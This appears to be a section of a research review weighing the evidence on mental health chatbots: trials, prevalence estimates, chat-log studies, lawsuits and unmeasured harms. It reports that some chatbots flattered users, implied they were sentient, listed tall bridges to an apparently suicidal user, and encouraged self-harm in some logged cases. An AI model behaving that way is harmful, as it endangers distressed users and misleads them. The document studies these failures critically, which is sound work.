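Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested a general model directly in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They randomly assigned adults to one of three groups for three weeks and analysed data from 147 of them. Of these, 44 had sessions with ChatMind, an app built to deliver solution-focused therapy, in which the client looks for a small step that would improve the situation. Another 60 talked to ChatGPT, mostly running GPT-4o, about whatever was bothering them. The remaining 43 only filled in the questionnaires.

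| Outcome, compared with no chatbot | ChatMind | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, main questionnaire | −0.47 | −0.44 |
| Depression, second questionnaire | −0.25 | −0.12 |
| Anxiety | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Well-being | +0.12 | +0.20 |

The table gives effects in standard deviations. Only the two in the first row were statistically significant, and the two chatbots didn't differ significantly on any outcome. ChatGPT users were more likely to complete all nine sessions (62% against 39%).

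This result favours the university's inference, since a general model with no therapeutic design did about as well as a product made for the purpose. But the evidence is weak. With groups of 44 and 60, a comparison between the chatbots has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The trial could easily have missed a difference between them nearly as large as the advantage of either over nothing. Kuta and colleagues planned it as a pilot and didn't correct ChatGPT's results for having tested four outcomes. A simple correction multiplies the p-value for depression by four, from .02 to .08, which is no longer significant.

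The participants also differed from the students the university worries about most. The trial excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment and recruited partly through a well-being app owned by ChatMind's parent company. Nobody reported a safety incident, but few would be expected among 104 chatbot users who were mostly not in crisis.

Comparing a chatbot with an activity that takes similar effort is a better test than comparing it with doing nothing. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), some participants discussed emotional topics with a chatbot while others wrote about the same topics in a journal. The chatbot group felt happier afterwards, so putting a problem into words can't explain the whole benefit. However, the study measured happiness at that moment, not recovery from an illness.

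### Little sign yet that newer technology helps clients more

Kuta and colleagues found some effect on depression and none on anxiety, and larger collections of trials show the same pattern. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies with 1,301 participants and found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations compared with control groups. For anxiety, eight studies with 1,161 participants gave an effect of 0.03, and the true benefit is unlikely to exceed 0.15. Therabot's effect of 0.84 is far above that. Its participants may have had more room to improve, or the comparison with a waiting list may have inflated the effect.

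Years before ChatGPT, a simpler mental health chatbot had the same size of effect on depression as ChatGPT did in Kuta and colleagues' trial, and against a harder comparison. In 2017, in the first randomised trial of a mental health chatbot, students used Woebot, which taught techniques from CBT, for two weeks. According to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, their depression fell by about 0.44 standard deviations more than that of students who received only information. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials with adolescents and young adults, found the most reliable effects for chatbots that choose from a stock of prepared replies. Its estimate for chatbots that generate their own text was too imprecise to distinguish a large effect from none.

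These trials differed in their participants, length of treatment and control groups, so the equal effects may be a coincidence. But they raise the possibility that much of the benefit for mild depression comes from being prompted to reflect and take a small step, which doesn't require a very capable model. Capability could still matter a great deal for people in crisis, whom trials like these mostly exclude.

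A direct test would randomly assign clients to two general models with very different index scores. It would need about 390 people per group (15.7/0.2²) to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. None of the trials described here made that comparison.

### How many people in distress use ChatGPT

Trials have followed a few hundred people at a time, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. That month, OpenAI estimated what percentages of them showed signs of serious trouble, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted those percentages into numbers of people.

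| Signs of | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show more than one kind of sign, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. The suicide figure for messages is broader than the one for users because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

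OpenAI warns that these estimates could change considerably as its methods improve. Rare conditions are hard to count automatically, even with a very accurate classifier. Suppose that 0.10% of users are planning suicide, and that the classifier catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.07% of everyone else. It then flags 0.08% of users correctly and 0.07% wrongly, which adds up to OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%, but nearly half of the flagged users are false alarms. The estimate can also be too low if people hide what they mean.

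These figures describe ChatGPT's users and don't measure its effect on them. Suicidal thoughts are common without any chatbot. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 seriously considered suicide in 2024. That yearly figure for one age group can't be compared directly with the weekly 0.15% for users of all ages, but it makes the 0.15% less surprising.

The university would also want to know how often ChatGPT answers these people badly. OpenAI estimated that its October update had cut replies that broke its rules by 65% in real conversations about suicide and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. It didn't publish the starting rates, so the 65% fall could be from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even a published rate would depend on who judged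 the replies.

### How much use counts as seeking support

Estimates of ordinary emotional support vary even more, mainly because researchers define it differently. epocrates reports on an analysis of 620,699 publicly available ChatGPT conversations. About 1,300 (0.21%) involved a real person seeking help with a psychological problem, while about 30,400 (4.90%) contained any mental health content. Public conversations probably underrepresent private distress, since few people would publish a conversation about it.

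Surveys produce much higher numbers than conversation counts because they count people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a representative survey in which 24% of US adults had used chatbots for mental health, as well as Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are emotional in nature. Both can be true if many people seek support occasionally but use chatbots mostly for other things. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports survey estimates ranging from roughly 25% to 50% and notes that there are hardly any for people who are already patients.

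Transluce has released MHUsage, a dataset that describes how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. To produce it, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves, according to Axios. This protects users' privacy. Because the dataset describes how people write to a chatbot, it can't show whether they felt better a week later.

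### Chat logs from people who came to harm

Full conversations from real users are much rarer. Jared Moore, the lead author of the chat-log study, had earlier tested models with invented messages. In one test, someone who had apparently lost a job asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. GPT-4o offered sympathy, then listed some. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* reports that this work convinced Moore simulations were not enough.

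Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. A language model labelled each message for 28 features, such as whether the user expressed a delusion.

About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and in about half, users and chatbots discussed whether the AI was sentient. The chatbots implied that they were conscious or had feelings in 21.2% of their messages, and attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. One participant started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Another died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

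Two researchers read every message that the labelling model had marked as suicidal and confirmed 69 of 81. After these messages, the chatbots acknowledged the person's pain in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. For violent thoughts, the researchers confirmed only 82 of 133 flagged messages. These many wrong flags, even in conversations full of disturbing material, are a good reason to be cautious about any prevalence estimate that relies on automatic labels.

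The logs show that the failures seen with Transluce's simulated users also occur with real users, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Many of the participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion. The rate of encouraging self-harm was 9.9% in this group, but it could be far lower among all suicidal users.

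The logs also can't establish cause and effect. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Declarations of love may keep people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation are also more likely both to declare love and to stay, and the chatbot may just be responding in kind.

### Deaths, delusions and lawsuits

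The most serious reports come from families. Matthew and Maria Raine are suing OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide. According to Platformer, they allege that OpenAI shortened its safety testing and weakened its safeguards against self-harm to keep users engaged. They also allege that the company instructed ChatGPT to continue conversations about self-harm instead of changing the subject or ending them. OpenAI has expressed its "deepest sympathies" to the family and is fighting the lawsuit.

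In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging dependency, delusions and suicide. Florida has also sued OpenAI, and Google faces lawsuits over suicides. A mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died. Character.AI has since said it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. When Axios asked about Transluce's evaluation, OpenAI said that responding to users in crisis was "an ongoing priority area", and Google said that Gemini "continues to improve".

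*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes such claims as unadjudicated allegations. A lawsuit can still provide useful evidence before a verdict. If a genuine transcript shows a chatbot explaining a method of suicide, then that chatbot was able to do so, and a service has to plan for the possibility. The transcript alone may not establish whether the reply caused the death.

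News reports are also a poor guide to frequency because they favour severe cases. Researchers writing in Stuff (2026) analysed 71 news articles covering 36 mental health crises linked to chatbots. The articles concentrated on suicides and hospital admissions. Smaller effects, such as a student sleeping slightly worse or feeling calmer and going to bed, rarely make the news. In the journal version, Chung and colleagues (2026) conclude that only formal safety monitoring can establish whether the reported harms match real clinical patterns.

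Moore and colleagues cite a study of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whom chatbots may have harmed. The notes could miss other cases, because psychiatrists may not ask about chatbots and people who never see a psychiatrist don't appear in them.

Calculating a rate of harm requires knowing how many distressed people have used a chatbot and how many of them it made worse. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* says that no reliable estimate of the rate exists. Counting cases doesn't help, as an invented example shows. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users, and 1 in 10,000 would die by suicide each year if it didn't exist. That is 80,000 deaths a year, and many of those people would have talked to the chatbot first. Suppose it then contributes to 200 further deaths and prevents 1,000. Reporters could find transcripts from the 200, and alarming ones from among the 80,000,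 but the 1,000 prevented deaths would leave almost no trace. The news might therefore look much the same if the chatbot had contributed to 1,000 deaths and prevented 200.

### Whether distress leads to chatbots or chatbots to distress

Surveys with thousands of participants avoid some of these problems, but they can't easily separate cause from effect. People who rely heavily on chatbots tend to be lonelier, more anxious and more depressed, which might be because chatbots make people lonely or because lonely people turn to chatbots.

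Diel and colleagues describe two studies that help separate these explanations. One measured anxiety, depression and dependence on chatbots twice in 3,843 adolescents. Earlier anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but earlier dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. This suggests that distress comes first, at least in that age group.

The other was a randomised trial with 981 participants. The assigned conditions had no significant effect, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse social and psychological outcomes and showed more signs of dependence. A survey would have found only this association, and readers could easily have concluded that the chatbot caused the harm.

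The trial doesn't prove that heavy use is harmless, because the researchers could randomise only the conditions, not how much participants came to depend on the chatbot. Distress and use could also increase each other. A lonely student might start talking to a chatbot because she has no friends nearby, then turn down an invitation because the chatbot is easier.

### Harms that nobody has measured

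Diel and colleagues screened 3,137 articles on harms to mental health and included 119. In the 32 conceptual papers among these, they found 22 kinds of harm, from false medical information to the sudden shutdown of a chatbot someone depends on. These papers contain arguments that such harms are possible, but no measurements of how common or severe they are.

Empirical studies mostly measure what chatbots write. Of 29 studies on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested them with invented messages or benchmarks, and only two examined interactions between patients and chatbots. Tests with invented messages don't show whether a user would follow a harmful reply, argue with it or ignore it. Diel and colleagues found no research on how flattery from a chatbot affects users' symptoms, although flattery is one of the most discussed risks. Six of the seven articles on delusions and psychosis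 were conceptual.

There is more research on dependence, with 36 articles, but its construct validity is a problem. In one study, 76% of 1,000 users had questionnaire scores indicating light to moderate dependence. Researchers have often adapted such questionnaires from scales for smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has checked them against clinical assessments. A student who enjoys talking to a chatbot every evening might score as dependent without being any worse off.

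Diel and colleagues deliberately left articles about benefits out of their review, so, as they acknowledge, its long list of harms can't show that chatbots do more harm than good. They also note that many users find their bonds with chatbots positive. The only survey among the 29 studies on support suggested that ordinary users rarely encounter harmful content.

The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* describes a meeting where experts agreed that chatbots are probably harming some people but that nobody can measure how many. They also thought ChatGPT and Gemini were good at responding quickly to distress and pointing people to reliable help. For a student who would otherwise tell nobody, that could be the most important thing a chatbot does. To find out whether this works, a service would have to follow up all its users, including those who never complained, and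 record who reached a counsellor as well as who got worse.
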